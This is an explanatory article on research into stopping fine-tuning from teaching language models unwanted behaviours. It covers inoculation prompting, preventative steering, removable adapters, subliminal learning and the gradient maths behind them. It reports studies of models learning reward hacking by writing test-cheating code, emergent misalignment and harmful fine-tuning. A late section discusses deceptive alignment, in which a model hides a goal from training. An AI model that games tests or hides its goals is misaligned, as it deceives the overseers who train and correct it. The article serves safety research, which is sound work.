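# Whether a model that already predicts a behaviour resists further learning of it

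## What it means for a model to predict a behaviour already

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained language model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it to fit a general model to a particular job, but it often teaches more than they intended. For example, a model fine-tuned on programs written by people who cut corners learns to cut corners as well as to program. Since 2023, several research groups have tried to prevent this by using some temporary means to make the model show the unwanted behaviour during fine-tuning. They remove that means afterwards, hoping that the model itself has not learned the behaviour.

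In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model, Qwen-2-7B, on Python exercises that each came with one visible test. Every example answer cheated by returning the value needed to pass that test, and would have failed on other inputs. In some training runs the prompt contained only the exercise, while in others it also asked for the cheating, for instance with the line "Your code should only work on the provided test case". The team then gave the models new exercises without such a request. The models trained with the most effective requests cheated less, and solved more exercises properly, than models trained on the same answers without a request.

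Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, found a larger effect in three bigger models. After ordinary fine-tuning on cheating answers, the models cheated 96, 99 and 87 per cent of the time under prompts that did not ask for cheating. When the training prompts had asked for it, the rate was about 5 per cent for all three. But the training set also included honest solutions, so the drop can't be attributed entirely to the request.

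This kind of cheating is an example of reward hacking, which means earning the training reward in a way the designers did not intend. Reward hacking is fairly mild compared with emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example leads to broadly harmful behaviour. *Inoculation Prompting* by Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), a separate paper with the same main title, describes the best-known case, from earlier work by Betley and colleagues, in which models trained to write insecure code also began to promote anti-human views. Harmful fine-tuning, whether deliberate or accidental, removes a model's safe behaviour, such as its refusal to explain how to build a bomb. *Making Harmful Behaviors Unlearnable for Large Language Models* by Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) cites earlier research which found that a few harmful examples can be enough to do this, and that even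 harmless examples can weaken a model's safety.

The usual explanation for why asking for bad behaviour in training reduces it later is that training changes a model in response to its errors. A model that already writes cheating code because the prompt asks for it makes few errors on examples of such code, so training on them changes it little. Without the request, the model should cheat about as rarely as it did before training.

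Wichers and colleagues say that the request removes the "optimization pressure" to internalise the behaviour. Tan and colleagues say that the prompt narrows a gap between what the model does at the start and what the examples show. Bergen, Bhalla and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, call it "explaining away", meaning that the prompt accounts for the behaviour and the update to the model no longer has to. All three are describing the same hypothesis, so their agreement is not evidence for it.

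Qwen-2-7B does not fit the idea that a model resists learning a behaviour it already predicts. None of the requests that Wichers and colleagues tried made it cheat before fine-tuning, but several still protected it from learning to cheat. Mixtral, an instruction-trained model in the same study, fits better. It tended to write more correct programs after fine-tuning with requests that had a higher elicitation strength (how strongly a prompt brings out a behaviour before fine-tuning), with a correlation of 0.57.

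### How a model predicts, and how training changes it

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To produce an answer, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. So for a language model, showing a behaviour and predicting it are nearly the same. A model that flatters its users, for example, gives high probability to flattering continuations. Researchers often call a behaviour a trait if they can score it across many responses.

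The model calculates the probabilities using its weights, usually billions of numbers that stay the same from one conversation to the next. At each layer of the network, it computes a list of numbers for each token and passes it to the next layer. These intermediate results, called activations, depend on the text and are gone once the calculation is over. Training changes the weights, but a prompt can change the model's behaviour through the activations alone.

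Suppose an exercise asks for a function that squares a number, and the visible test checks that 3 gives 9. The cheating answer in the training set reads "return 9". After the word "return", a competent model will predict something like "n * n", and might give the token "9" a probability of only 0.01. (The probabilities in this example are invented.) The prediction error for each token is the difference between the model's probability and the target, which is 1 for the token in the training example and 0 for all the others, so the error on "9" is 0.99.

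The loss is the number that training lowers. For a language model, the loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token. A probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6, and a probability of 1 gives a loss of zero. These losses are averaged over all the tokens in the examples. The "correct" token is the one in the training example, whether or not anyone would approve of it.

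Training next computes the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. It then moves the weights a small step against the gradient, and a rule called the optimiser sets the exact size of each step. After enough steps on examples like this one, the model gives "9" a high probability, and does the same for the corresponding token in exercises it wasn't trained on.

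If the request to cheat is placed before the same exercise, the weights and the example answer stay the same, but the activations change, and the model might now give "9" a probability of 0.8. The error falls to 0.2 and the loss to about 0.22. Zhou and colleagues conclude that when the error is small, the gradient is also small, so the weights hardly change and the model learns almost nothing from the example. The whole approach depends on this conclusion.

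An adapter is a small set of added weights that developers can train, freeze or remove separately from the model. The most common kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Developers mostly use adapters to save money, since they can train only the added weights and leave the model's billions of original weights unchanged. Adapters are useful here because developers can remove them after training.

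### By default, on request, or with an aid

"The model already predicts this behaviour" can describe three different situations, and the claim has different consequences in each.

A model may show the behaviour by default, under ordinary prompts, in which case further examples of it should change the model very little. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in a model fine-tuned, without any protection, on the answers of an "evil" persona. The paper measures how well the training signal lined up with a direction in the activations associated with evil answers, where a positive value means that training is strengthening the trait. The value fell from 0.0122 at the start to −0.0041 at the end, by which time the model scored about 92 out of 100 for evil, so training was no longer pushing the model towards the trait once it had acquired it.

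In the simplest version of the claim, the model already shows the behaviour by default. This is also the least useful version, because the model already has the behaviour it was supposed to be protected from. Zhou and colleagues set it aside for that reason. A model that gives harmful answers by default would have little to learn from harmful data, but nobody could deploy it.

People who say that a model "already knows" a behaviour often mean, though, that it will show the behaviour on request. GPT-4.1 could already write good Spanish before Tan and colleagues fine-tuned it on mathematics problems with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. After the fine-tuning, it still learned to answer unrelated questions in Spanish, and in capitals. Africa and Holmes report a similar result for code that cheats. Before fine-tuning, their three models cheated 32, 97 and 40 per cent of the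 time when a prompt asked them to. The model at 97 per cent had almost nothing to learn about how to cheat, but ordinary fine-tuning still made cheating its default.

This is consistent with the claim, because the loss depends on the probabilities the model gives under the training prompt, not under some other prompt. If a mathematics question does not mention Spanish, GPT-4.1 gives Spanish words a low probability, so training it on a Spanish answer produces large errors and changes the weights. Its existing ability to write Spanish does not prevent this, because the prompt does not elicit it.

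Finally, a model may show the behaviour during fine-tuning only because of a training-time aid that developers add for this purpose and later remove. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the same Spanish answers in capitals, but began every example with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish". When tested without the instruction, the model almost never spoke Spanish but still often wrote in capitals. This roughly fits the claim, because the instruction leads the model to expect Spanish but not capitals, so most of what is left to learn concerns the capitals. The separation was imperfect, since GPT-4.1 learned the capitals less well than when it was trained without the instruction. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, did not have this problem.

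Protection is possible only with an aid of this kind because of a conflict that Zhou and colleagues identified. To avoid learning the unwanted behaviour, the model must predict it during fine-tuning, but the model must not show the behaviour in use. A model that misbehaves by default predicts the behaviour during fine-tuning but also shows it in use. If a model misbehaves only on request and the training prompts don't contain the request, it behaves well at the start and then learns to misbehave. An aid resolves the conflict because the training errors come from the model and the aid together, while the public uses the model alone.

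A model's ability to misbehave on request does not by itself protect it from learning the behaviour further, but it helps when the training prompts request that behaviour. If the model lacks the ability, such a prompt can do little. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that these requests did not reliably prevent learning of hate speech, which a safety-trained model refused to write even when asked, or of answers in a cipher, which the model could not yet produce.

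### The three aids

In inoculation prompting, developers fine-tune the model with an instruction to show the unwanted trait, then use the model without that instruction. In preventative steering, they add a vector, a fixed list of numbers that pushes the model towards the trait, to the model's activations during fine-tuning and leave it out afterwards. With a removable adapter, they first train the adapter to produce the trait, keep it attached and frozen while fine-tuning other weights, and detach it before using the model.

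Preventative steering is easy to confuse with steering a finished model. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) uses the latter for comparison, subtracting the trait's vector from the activations while the model writes an answer. This doesn't change the model's weights, so the model learns nothing from it.

"Already predicts" is a fair description of a model with a prompt or an adapter that works as intended, but only a loose description of one under strong steering. Riché and colleagues report that the loss on the training data starts lower with the adapter in place, and Grant and colleagues found that prompts requesting a trait lower the loss on examples of it. Both results are expected if the adapter and the prompts make the model predict the behaviour. But in the same experiments, a steering vector could raise the loss at the same strengths that protected the model,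 so strong steering can't simply be making the training examples more predictable.

In these experiments, "protects" normally means that the model rarely shows the trait under ordinary prompts once the aid is gone, though it may still be capable of it. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) concludes that inoculation lowers a behaviour's default expression without making the behaviour inaccessible. In *Conditional Misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and the resulting models still gave misaligned answers under several other system prompts, some of them benign. A learned behaviour is conditional if it appears mainly when some cue from training is present. A model with small errors under the aid may therefore never have learned the trait,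 or it may have learned to show it when something in the prompt resembles the aid.

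## The gradient argument and where it can fail

The idea that a model learns little from what it already predicts comes from a short piece of calculus. The calculus is correct, but it proves only that an error of exactly zero produces no change in the weights. Training-time aids leave small, nonzero errors, which can matter more than one would expect.

### From errors to weight changes

Before a language model produces probabilities, it gives each token $k$ in its vocabulary a score $z_k$, which can be any number. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

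$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Let $y$ be the list of targets, with a 1 for the correct token $c$ and 0s elsewhere. The loss, known as cross-entropy, is

$$L = -\log p_c = -z_c + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Differentiating this with respect to each score gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - y_k$$

The gradient with respect to the scores is the prediction error. In the "return 9" example, the model gave "9" a probability of 0.01. Suppose it gave "n" 0.90. The gradient is then −0.99 for "9", +0.90 for "n", and a total of +0.09 for all the other tokens, so training raises the score of "9" and takes the probability mostly from "n".

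The next step is to get from the scores to the weights. Let $J$ be the table of how fast each score changes as each weight changes (the Jacobian). By the chain rule, plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\, J^\top (p - y)$$

If $p$ equals $y$, the change is zero whatever $J$ is. That's the whole argument.

When the target is a single token, the error in the formula never quite reaches zero, because a softmax probability can't reach 1 unless a score is infinite. A small error can still produce a large update if $J$ is large, meaning that the scores are very sensitive to the weights. An answer also contains many tokens, and each adds its own error to the total.

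### How learning one example changes another

Developers who use a training-time aid mostly care about prompts that don't contain it. They need to know how training on one prompt changes the model's predictions on a different one. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, analyse fine-tuning in these terms, and Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), gives the derivation in full. If the model takes one small step of gradient descent on an example $x_u$ with target $y_u$, its log-probabilities on another input $x_o$ change by approximately

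$$\Delta \log p(x_o) \approx -\eta\; A(x_o)\; K(x_o, x_u)\; \big(p(x_u) - y_u\big)$$

The last factor is the error on the training example. $K$ equals $J(x_o)J(x_u)^\top$ and measures how similar the two inputs are to the model. It is large when the same weights affect the scores on both inputs. $A$ subtracts the average change in the scores, weighted by the current probabilities, because raising every score equally would leave the probabilities unchanged. The approximation ignores terms of order $\eta^2$.

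Ren's thesis illustrates the formula with a network that classifies handwritten digits. After one training step on an image of a 4, the network gave more probability to "4" when shown a 9, which looks similar, and its prediction for a 0 hardly changed. Ren and Sutherland suggest that something similar may happen in language models and could explain some hallucinations, in which a fine-tuned model answers one question with phrases or facts it learned from the answer to another. The formula applies most directly to a single prediction, so *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which uses it to study models that refuse harmless requests, considers only the first token of each response.

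Let $x_u$ be a prompt with the aid and $x_o$ the same prompt without it. An aid can keep the prediction on $x_o$ from changing by making the error on $x_u$ small, or by making $K$ small. The gradient argument covers only the first case. In the second, the weights may change a lot, but the change mainly affects prompts that resemble the aided one, so the model learns a conditional behaviour. Testing with ordinary prompts can't distinguish the two cases.

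### A model with one weight

A toy model shows how much protection a small error gives. Suppose a model either shows a behaviour or doesn't, and the probability that it does is

$$p = \sigma(w + a), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $w$ is the only trainable weight and starts at −3, so the model shows the behaviour about 5 per cent of the time. Developers set the aid $a$ to 6 during training and back to 0 afterwards. Every training example shows the behaviour, so the target is always 1.

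Without the aid, the first prediction is $\sigma(-3) = 0.047$ and the size of the error is 0.953. With the aid, the prediction is $\sigma(3) = 0.953$ and the error is 0.047, about 20 times smaller. Changing $w$ moves the aided and unaided scores by the same amount, so the similarity between the two prompts in the decomposition is as high as it can be, and any protection has to come from the smaller error.

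To see what happens over a whole training run, it helps to use gradient flow, an idealised version of gradient descent that takes infinitely many tiny steps. Time then stands for the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, so time 10 corresponds to 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. The weight grows at the rate $1 - p$. Writing $z$ for $w + a$, the solution is

$$z + e^{z} = z_0 + e^{z_0} + t$$

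where $z_0$ is the starting value: −3 without the aid and 3 with it. Solving for $w$ and then removing the aid gives these probabilities of the behaviour:

| Training time | Trained without the aid | Trained with the aid, then tested without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.72 |

At time 10 the aid seems to have prevented almost all learning, but by time 1,000 the model shows the behaviour most of the time, even though every training step involved only a small error. The model's unaided probability of the behaviour reaches one half at about time 4 when it trains without the aid and at about time 386 when it trains with it. The aid therefore slows learning roughly a hundredfold but doesn't stop it.

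A hundredfold delay may well be enough in practice, since fine-tuning runs are often short. A stronger aid also lengthens the delay more than proportionally. Late in training, $w$ is close to $\log t - a$, so each extra unit of $a$ multiplies the time needed to reach a given level by about 2.7. But the model can still learn the behaviour if a developer trains for longer or raises the learning rate.

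The result is quite different if only 70 per cent of the examples show the behaviour. With the aid, the model starts out predicting the behaviour 95 per cent of the time, which is too often, so training pushes $w$ down until $\sigma(w + 6) = 0.7$, at $w \approx -5.15$. Once developers remove the aid, the model shows the behaviour about 0.6 per cent of the time, well below the 5 per cent it started with. A model trained on the same data without the aid would show it 70 per cent of the time.

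In this model, an aid that overshoots the data trains the behaviour out as well as protecting against it. An aid worth less than about 3.85 would undershoot, and $w$ would rise. Grant and colleagues observed something like this overshoot with strong steering vectors, which supplied more of the trait than was needed to fit the data, so training acted against the trait. An explanation based only on small errors would miss this effect, because it comes from a fairly large error in the opposite direction.

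The toy model leaves out nearly everything about a real network. In particular, unlike the linear model of inoculation prompting, it has no weight that could learn to respond to the aid itself.

### Small errors that persist

In the toy model, small errors add up because they all have the same sign. Over a long training run on real data, a small, steady push towards the unwanted behaviour can also add up, rather than getting lost among the many other things the model is learning.

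In an experiment in Ren's thesis, a small network learned to sort points into three classes, with a few points wrongly labelled. At first, the prediction for a mislabelled point moved towards its true class because the network was learning from correctly labelled points nearby. As the network got those neighbours right, their errors shrank and they had less effect on the prediction. The mislabelled point's own error remained, so the prediction reversed and moved towards the wrong label.

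In fine-tuning with an aid, the model starts with a small error on the unwanted behaviour and a large error on the useful skill. As it learns the skill, the skill error shrinks, so the remaining error on the behaviour makes up a growing share of the gradient. Stopping once the model has learned the skill is therefore safer than training until the loss stops falling.

### An average of zero

When a behaviour appears in only some training examples, the best a model can do is match its frequency. The average gradient is then zero, but the gradient on each example is not. In the 70 per cent case, once training has settled, each example with the behaviour pushes $w$ up with a gradient of size 0.3, and each example without it pushes $w$ down with a gradient of size 0.7. These cancel on average, since 0.7 × 0.3 equals 0.3 × 0.7. A single batch rarely has the behaviour in exactly 70 per cent of its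 examples, so $w$ keeps fluctuating around its resting point.

A bigger problem is that a real model can distinguish between prompts. Suppose the 70 per cent of examples with the behaviour are all coding questions, and the 30 per cent without it are all history questions. An aid that makes the model show the behaviour 70 per cent of the time on every prompt matches the overall frequency, but the model then predicts the behaviour too rarely on coding questions and too often on history questions. The two groups affect partly different weights, so their gradients don't cancel, and the model learns to show the behaviour on coding questions. In general, the average gradient is zero across all the weights only if the aided model matches the data separately on every kind of prompt it can distinguish. If the training set is small and the model sees it many times, each example can count as its own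 kind of prompt, because the model may memorise it.

The match is exact when developers train a model on answers it wrote itself, with the same prompt in place for writing and training. The answers are then samples from the model's own distribution, so the expected gradient is zero at the start of training. Filtering the answers, or using a different model to write them, breaks the match.

### Small errors that point somewhere harmful

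The direction of the error matters as well as its size, as a phenomenon called subliminal learning shows. Cloud and colleagues first reported it in July 2025, and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) summarises and builds on their main experiment. In that experiment, a "teacher" model with a prompt telling it to love owls wrote sequences of numbers, and the researchers filtered out anything that referred to owls. A "student", which was the same model without the prompt, then trained on the numbers and came to prefer owls too.

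A reader would find no sign of owls in those numbers, and the prompt had little effect on most of the tokens the teacher wrote. According to Blank and colleagues, earlier work by Schrodi and colleagues traced the signal to a small number of positions where teachers with different preferences would have chosen different tokens.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about why this happens. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, write its core as follows. Teacher and student start from the same weights $\theta_0$, and the teacher then moves by a small amount $\Delta\theta_T$ as it acquires a trait. On whatever data the student will train on, the teacher's outputs shift by about $J\,\Delta\theta_T$. That shift is the gap the student has to close, so its first training step is proportional to

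$$J^\top J\, \Delta\theta_T$$

The inner product of this step with the teacher's move, $\Delta\theta_T$, is $\lVert J\,\Delta\theta_T \rVert^2$, which is never negative. The student's first step therefore can't point away from the teacher's move, and it points partly towards it whenever the teacher's outputs on the data have changed. If the teacher's move was itself one small gradient step towards the trait, a small student step also improves the student on the trait or leaves it level, whatever the topic of the data.

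The theorem is consistent with the claim that zero error gives zero update, because a student that already matches the teacher on the data has $J\,\Delta\theta_T = 0$, so its parameters don't change. But the theorem undermines the inference that a small error is harmless. It is also a local result that holds best when the teacher has moved only a little, which is when the errors are small. Zhang and Chen found that a student's performance rose and then fell as they let the teacher move further from the shared starting point.

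An aid could run into this problem when the training answers come from a model closely related to the student model. Suppose the answers come from a malicious model and the aid makes the student imitate only its rudeness. The rudeness then produces little error, but the student could still learn from the remaining errors, which reflect everything else that distinguishes the malicious model. Conversely, putting the owl prompt back into the student's training examples should prevent most of the transfer, because the student would then be training on something very close to its own output.

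#### Beyond a single step

The theorem covers a single step, but real training takes thousands. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) derive the same guarantee with a decomposition like Ren and Sutherland's. They point out that the exact symmetry behind the guarantee breaks down over many steps, as the weights drift and examples interfere with each other, but they argue that part of the alignment survives.

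Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested this on a small network with one output for each of the ten digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher was trained to recognise handwritten digits. The student started from the same initial weights and was trained only to copy the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. Its training included no images of digits, but it classified 55 per cent of test digits correctly, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing.

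At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the student's gradient with the gradient that would have taught it digits directly. The two were almost perpendicular. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged 0.0075 and wasn't positive on about a fifth of the steps. The shared component averaged less than one per cent of the gradient's length, but it was enough to teach the student digits, a task it was never given. When they removed this component wherever it was positive, accuracy on digits fell to 10 per cent, while the student copied the extra outputs as well as before.

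They also tried a milder remedy called liminal training, which penalises the student for departing from its starting behaviour and gradually relaxes the penalty. This weakened the alignment early on, and the student learned digits more slowly, but it caught up as the penalty faded and finished at 49 per cent. The aid in the toy model also weakened the push, and it too delayed the learning without preventing it.

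Removing the harmful component completely is not a practical defence, because it requires knowing the harmful gradient in advance. The right component may also be harder to find in a language model. When Grant and colleagues removed the part of the activation gradient along their "evil" direction, an unprotected model still became almost as evil as it had without the removal.

#### How far the danger extends

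Some errors are harmless to a given behaviour. Zhang and Chen trained networks to recognise both digits and items of clothing, then trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals. The student learned only from the teacher's digit scores. In convolutional networks, a standard design for images, the confusion hardly passed to the student. In a narrow, fully connected network, the student made the swap about 41 per cent as often as the teacher, and in a simulated quantum network 95 per cent as often. The transfer depended on how much of the teacher's relevant change showed up in the digit scores. In terms of the theorem, $J\,\Delta\theta_T$ can be close to zero for the harmful part of the change.

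The theorem also assumes that teacher and student share a starting point. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that some transfer still occurs between models that differ in their initial weights, training data, size or architecture, though it is much weaker. They gave small language models a preference for an animal, had them write numbers, and trained other models on the numbers. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97 per cent of students ended up with a stronger preference than any of the control models, and the median gain among them was 35 percentage points. When the two had different initial weights and had seen their training data in a different order, 19 per cent did, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

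Tang and colleagues also looked for the feature of the teacher's numbers that transmitted the preference. They replaced the numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, which destroyed any pattern in their order. In the Pythia models, 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer remained, compared with only 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo, another model family. So at least in some models, a slight change in how often certain numbers appear can shift a preference about animals.

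### Optimisers that enlarge small gradients

The formula $\Delta\theta = -\eta J^\top(p-y)$ describes plain gradient descent. Many training runs use Adam or a similar optimiser instead, and Ren's thesis leaves these to future work. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of recent gradients and a running average $v$ of their squares. Leaving aside a correction for the first few steps, it changes the weight by

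$$\Delta\theta_i = -\eta\,\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{v_i} + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If an aid makes every gradient 20 times smaller, $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ both become 20 times smaller, and the step stays the same.

The toy model's hundredfold delay disappears under a simplified Adam that keeps only the sign of each gradient and always takes a step of size $\eta$. The aid doesn't change the sign, so at a learning rate of $\eta = 0.01$, $w$ climbs from −3 to 0 in 300 steps with or without it.

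Real fine-tuning data offer some protection against this because they contain more than the unwanted behaviour. If a weight also helps with a skill that the model predicts badly, the skill's large gradients determine $v$, and the behaviour's small gradient stays small by comparison. Weights that affect only the behaviour don't get this protection. Under Adam, an aid therefore helps most when it makes the behaviour much more predictable than the rest of the data, and helps little when it shrinks every error equally.

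Blank and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that this kind of rescaling can matter. They found that number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats produced a small but consistent gradient along a direction associated with cats. Students trained with Adam picked up the preference, but students trained with plain gradient descent did not, even though they reached a similarly low loss. The team traced the difference to a small fraction of the adapter's weights, whose gradients were large enough to dominate plain gradient descent. Adam scales down the updates to those weights, so the smaller, consistent gradient has more influence on training.

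Their conclusion that subliminal learning in language models requires optimisers like Adam now seems too strong. Tang and colleagues obtained subliminal learning in Pythia-160M with plain gradient descent by using a much higher learning rate, and *Subliminal Steering* (2026) also reports transfer with plain gradient descent after enough searching for suitable settings. Blank and colleagues had tried and failed to reproduce a result of this kind.

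Still, the findings are compatible with the more modest conclusion that a small gradient alone is not enough to predict how much a model will learn. That also depends on the optimiser, the learning rate and the rest of the data. Raising the learning rate enlarges every step, including those from small gradients, and Adam does something similar selectively, weight by weight.

### Low error in the wrong place

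A low error under one prompt is also weak evidence of a low error under another, as GPT-4.1's Spanish showed. Within a training set, an aid can likewise lower the error on most examples but not all.

In the toy model, an example without the aid produces a gradient about 20 times as large as an example with it at the start of training. If developers omit the aid from 5 per cent of the examples, those examples contribute slightly more than half of the total gradient towards the behaviour. An instruction that the model does not follow on 5 per cent of the prompts would have much the same effect.

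Averaging over tokens can hide such failures. In a 100-token answer, a single token might decide whether the program cheats. If the model gives the 99 ordinary tokens a probability of 0.9 each and the decisive one a probability of 0.01, the average loss is about 0.15. If it also gave the decisive token a probability of 0.9, the average would be about 0.11. Both averages look low, but in the first case the model still has nearly everything to learn about cheating. To check whether an aid makes a behaviour predictable, developers would need to measure the error on the tokens that express it. Grant and colleagues measured the average loss over whole responses and leave this more specific measurement to future work.

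### The same argument applied to goals

People also use a version of the gradient argument to predict what will happen to a model's goals. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) describes a possible failure called deceptive alignment, in which a model pursues the training objective only as a means to some other goal. The paper argues that a model which already scores well in training is under little pressure to change its goal. This follows because gradient descent responds only to changes in the loss, so a goal that makes no difference to the loss gets no gradient. Such a goal can still change, however, because updates made for other reasons act on the same weights. In the toy model with 70 per cent of examples, training returned $w$ to its resting point if it strayed, because moving in either direction made the predictions worse. Training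 doesn't correct changes to a goal in this way if the goal doesn't affect the score. And once the training data change so that the model makes errors again, the pressure returns. This applies to good goals as well as bad ones, so developers can't count on a well-behaved model to keep its goals through further training just because it has been scoring well.

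## The same idea before language models

Psychologists linked learning to prediction error decades before anyone fine-tuned a language model, and machine-learning researchers later used the same idea to control what a classifier learns. Other researchers have since tested the explanations in this older work and found that factors besides small errors were also involved.

### Blocking in animals

In classical conditioning, an animal learns that a signal predicts an event. A rabbit that keeps hearing a tone just before a puff of air hits its eye will start to blink at the tone. In 1969 the psychologist Leon Kamin described an effect called blocking. An animal first learns that a tone predicts an event. The experimenter then presents the tone and a light together before the same event, and the animal learns little about the light. Animals without the earlier tone training learn much more about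 it.

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule in 1972 that accounts for this. Each cue $i$ has a strength $V_i$, which is how much of the event the animal expects because of that cue. After each trial, the strength of every cue that was present changes by

$$\Delta V_i = \alpha_i \Big(\lambda - \sum_j V_j\Big)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the size of the event (zero if it doesn't happen), the sum is over all cues present, and $\alpha_i$ is a learning rate that can differ between cues. If the tone already predicts the whole event, the bracket is zero and the light gains nothing.

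Gradient descent gives the same rule for a model that adds up the strengths of the cues present and trains on half the squared error. In the formula $\Delta\theta = -\eta J^\top(p-y)$, $J$ would contain a 1 for each cue present and a 0 for each cue absent. The matching equations don't show that rabbits and language models learn by the same mechanism. The rule gives the light its own strength, whereas a language model processes the aid and everything else in the prompt with largely the same weights.

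Suppose the tone training stopped early, with the tone's strength at 0.9 and $\lambda$ at 1. If the two cues have equal learning rates, they split the remaining 0.1 and the light ends up at 0.05. Without the tone training, it would have reached 0.5. If the tone's strength were frozen, as a removable adapter is during fine-tuning, the light would gain the whole 0.1 but no more, however long training continued. The weight in the one-weight model of fine-tuning had no such limit, so blocking suggests more protection against further learning than we can expect in fine-tuning.

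Another explanation of blocking is that the animal learns to ignore the light because it adds no information. In terms of the rule, the light's learning rate falls, whether or not the error is small. Both explanations predict a weak response to the light, but they differ about later training on the light alone. The animal should learn slowly if it has learned to ignore the light, but at the normal speed if it only lacked an error to learn from.

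Allen, Padilla and Gluck (2002), in *Blocking in Rabbit Eyeblink Conditioning Is Not Due to Learned Inattention*, trained 18 rabbits in three equal groups. The blocking group had 700 trials with the tone, then 500 with the tone and light together. The control group had 700 blank trials, then the same 500 combined trials. When the researchers then presented the light alone, the blocking group blinked at it less often than the control group. Finally, both groups had 500 trials with the light and the air puff, as did a third group with no earlier training. The blocking group learned about the light at the same rate as the untrained rabbits, as error correction predicts.

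The blocking group also blinked at the light more than the untrained rabbits did over those last trials, which Allen and colleagues attributed to the combined training. So the tone had reduced learning about the light but not prevented it entirely. The groups were also small, with half a dozen rabbits each, so failing to find a difference between them is not strong evidence that none exists. The paper cites more direct support from Kim and colleagues (1998). As a rabbit comes to expect the air puff, a pathway from the cerebellum dampens the puff's signal in the brain. A drug that interfered with this pathway also disrupted blocking.

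A similar test would be possible with language models. If an aid prevented a model from learning a trait, the model should later learn that trait without the aid about as fast as a model that was never trained on the data. A model that had instead learned the trait as a conditional behaviour would probably be faster.

The evidence from people is less favourable to error correction. Allen and colleagues describe a study by Kruschke and Blair in which volunteers learned to diagnose diseases from symptoms. When a symptom learned earlier had blocked learning about a second one, the second was also harder to learn about in a later task, which suggests that people were not attending to it. In *Theory protection*, Spicer, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) first taught people that cue A led to an outcome, then showed A together with a second cue, B, and no outcome. A's prediction was badly wrong, whereas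 B, which was new in the first experiment, had predicted nothing. People nevertheless learned more about B than about A in all four experiments, including two in which B had no apparent error.

Spicer and colleagues suggest that people protect the beliefs they are confident about and attribute a surprise to whatever they are less sure of. They mainly argue against a later theory of Rescorla's, in which a cue's own error affects how much that cue changes. Under the 1972 Rescorla-Wagner rule, cues A and B share a single error when presented together, and would change equally if their learning rates were equal. Either way, the size of an error doesn't determine which part of the learner changes in response.

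### Classifiers trained around a known bias

In 2019, two teams independently built something close to a training-time aid for text classifiers. The classifiers had to label pairs of sentences by whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The usual training sets for this task have a bias, a superficial pattern that goes with the right answer in the training data but not in general. When the two sentences share most of their words, the answer is usually "entailment". A classifier trained on such data tends to learn this pattern, and will label "The doctor visited the lawyer" as entailing "The lawyer visited the doctor".

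Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, and He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, used the same remedy. They first trained a small helper model given only features related to the bias, such as the share of words in common. They then froze the helper and trained the main model to make the two models' combined prediction correct. After training, they dropped the helper and used the main model alone.

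If $b_k$ is the probability that the helper gives to answer $k$, and $p_k$ the probability from the main model, the combined prediction is

$$\hat p_k = \frac{p_k\, b_k}{\sum_j p_j\, b_j}$$

This is the same as adding $\log b_k$ to the main model's score $z_k$ before the softmax. Since the helper is frozen, the gradient has the familiar form

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = \hat p_k - y_k$$

The main model now trains on the error in the prediction it makes jointly with the helper. He et al. point out that if the helper predicts an example perfectly, the gradient is zero and there is "nothing to be learned". If the helper gives every answer the same probability, the main model trains as usual.

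For example, suppose the main model starts by giving each of the three answers a probability of one third, and the helper gives "entailment" a probability of 0.9 whenever the sentences share most of their words. If the answer is "entailment", the helper shrinks the error on it from −0.67 to −0.1. If the answer is something else, the error on "entailment" grows from +0.33 to +0.9. When 90 per cent of these pairs are entailments, these errors cancel on average, so training doesn't push the main model to associate shared words with entailment. It does push the model strongly to learn whatever distinguishes the exceptions. The helper therefore amplifies learning from the hard examples as well as suppressing learning from the easy ones.

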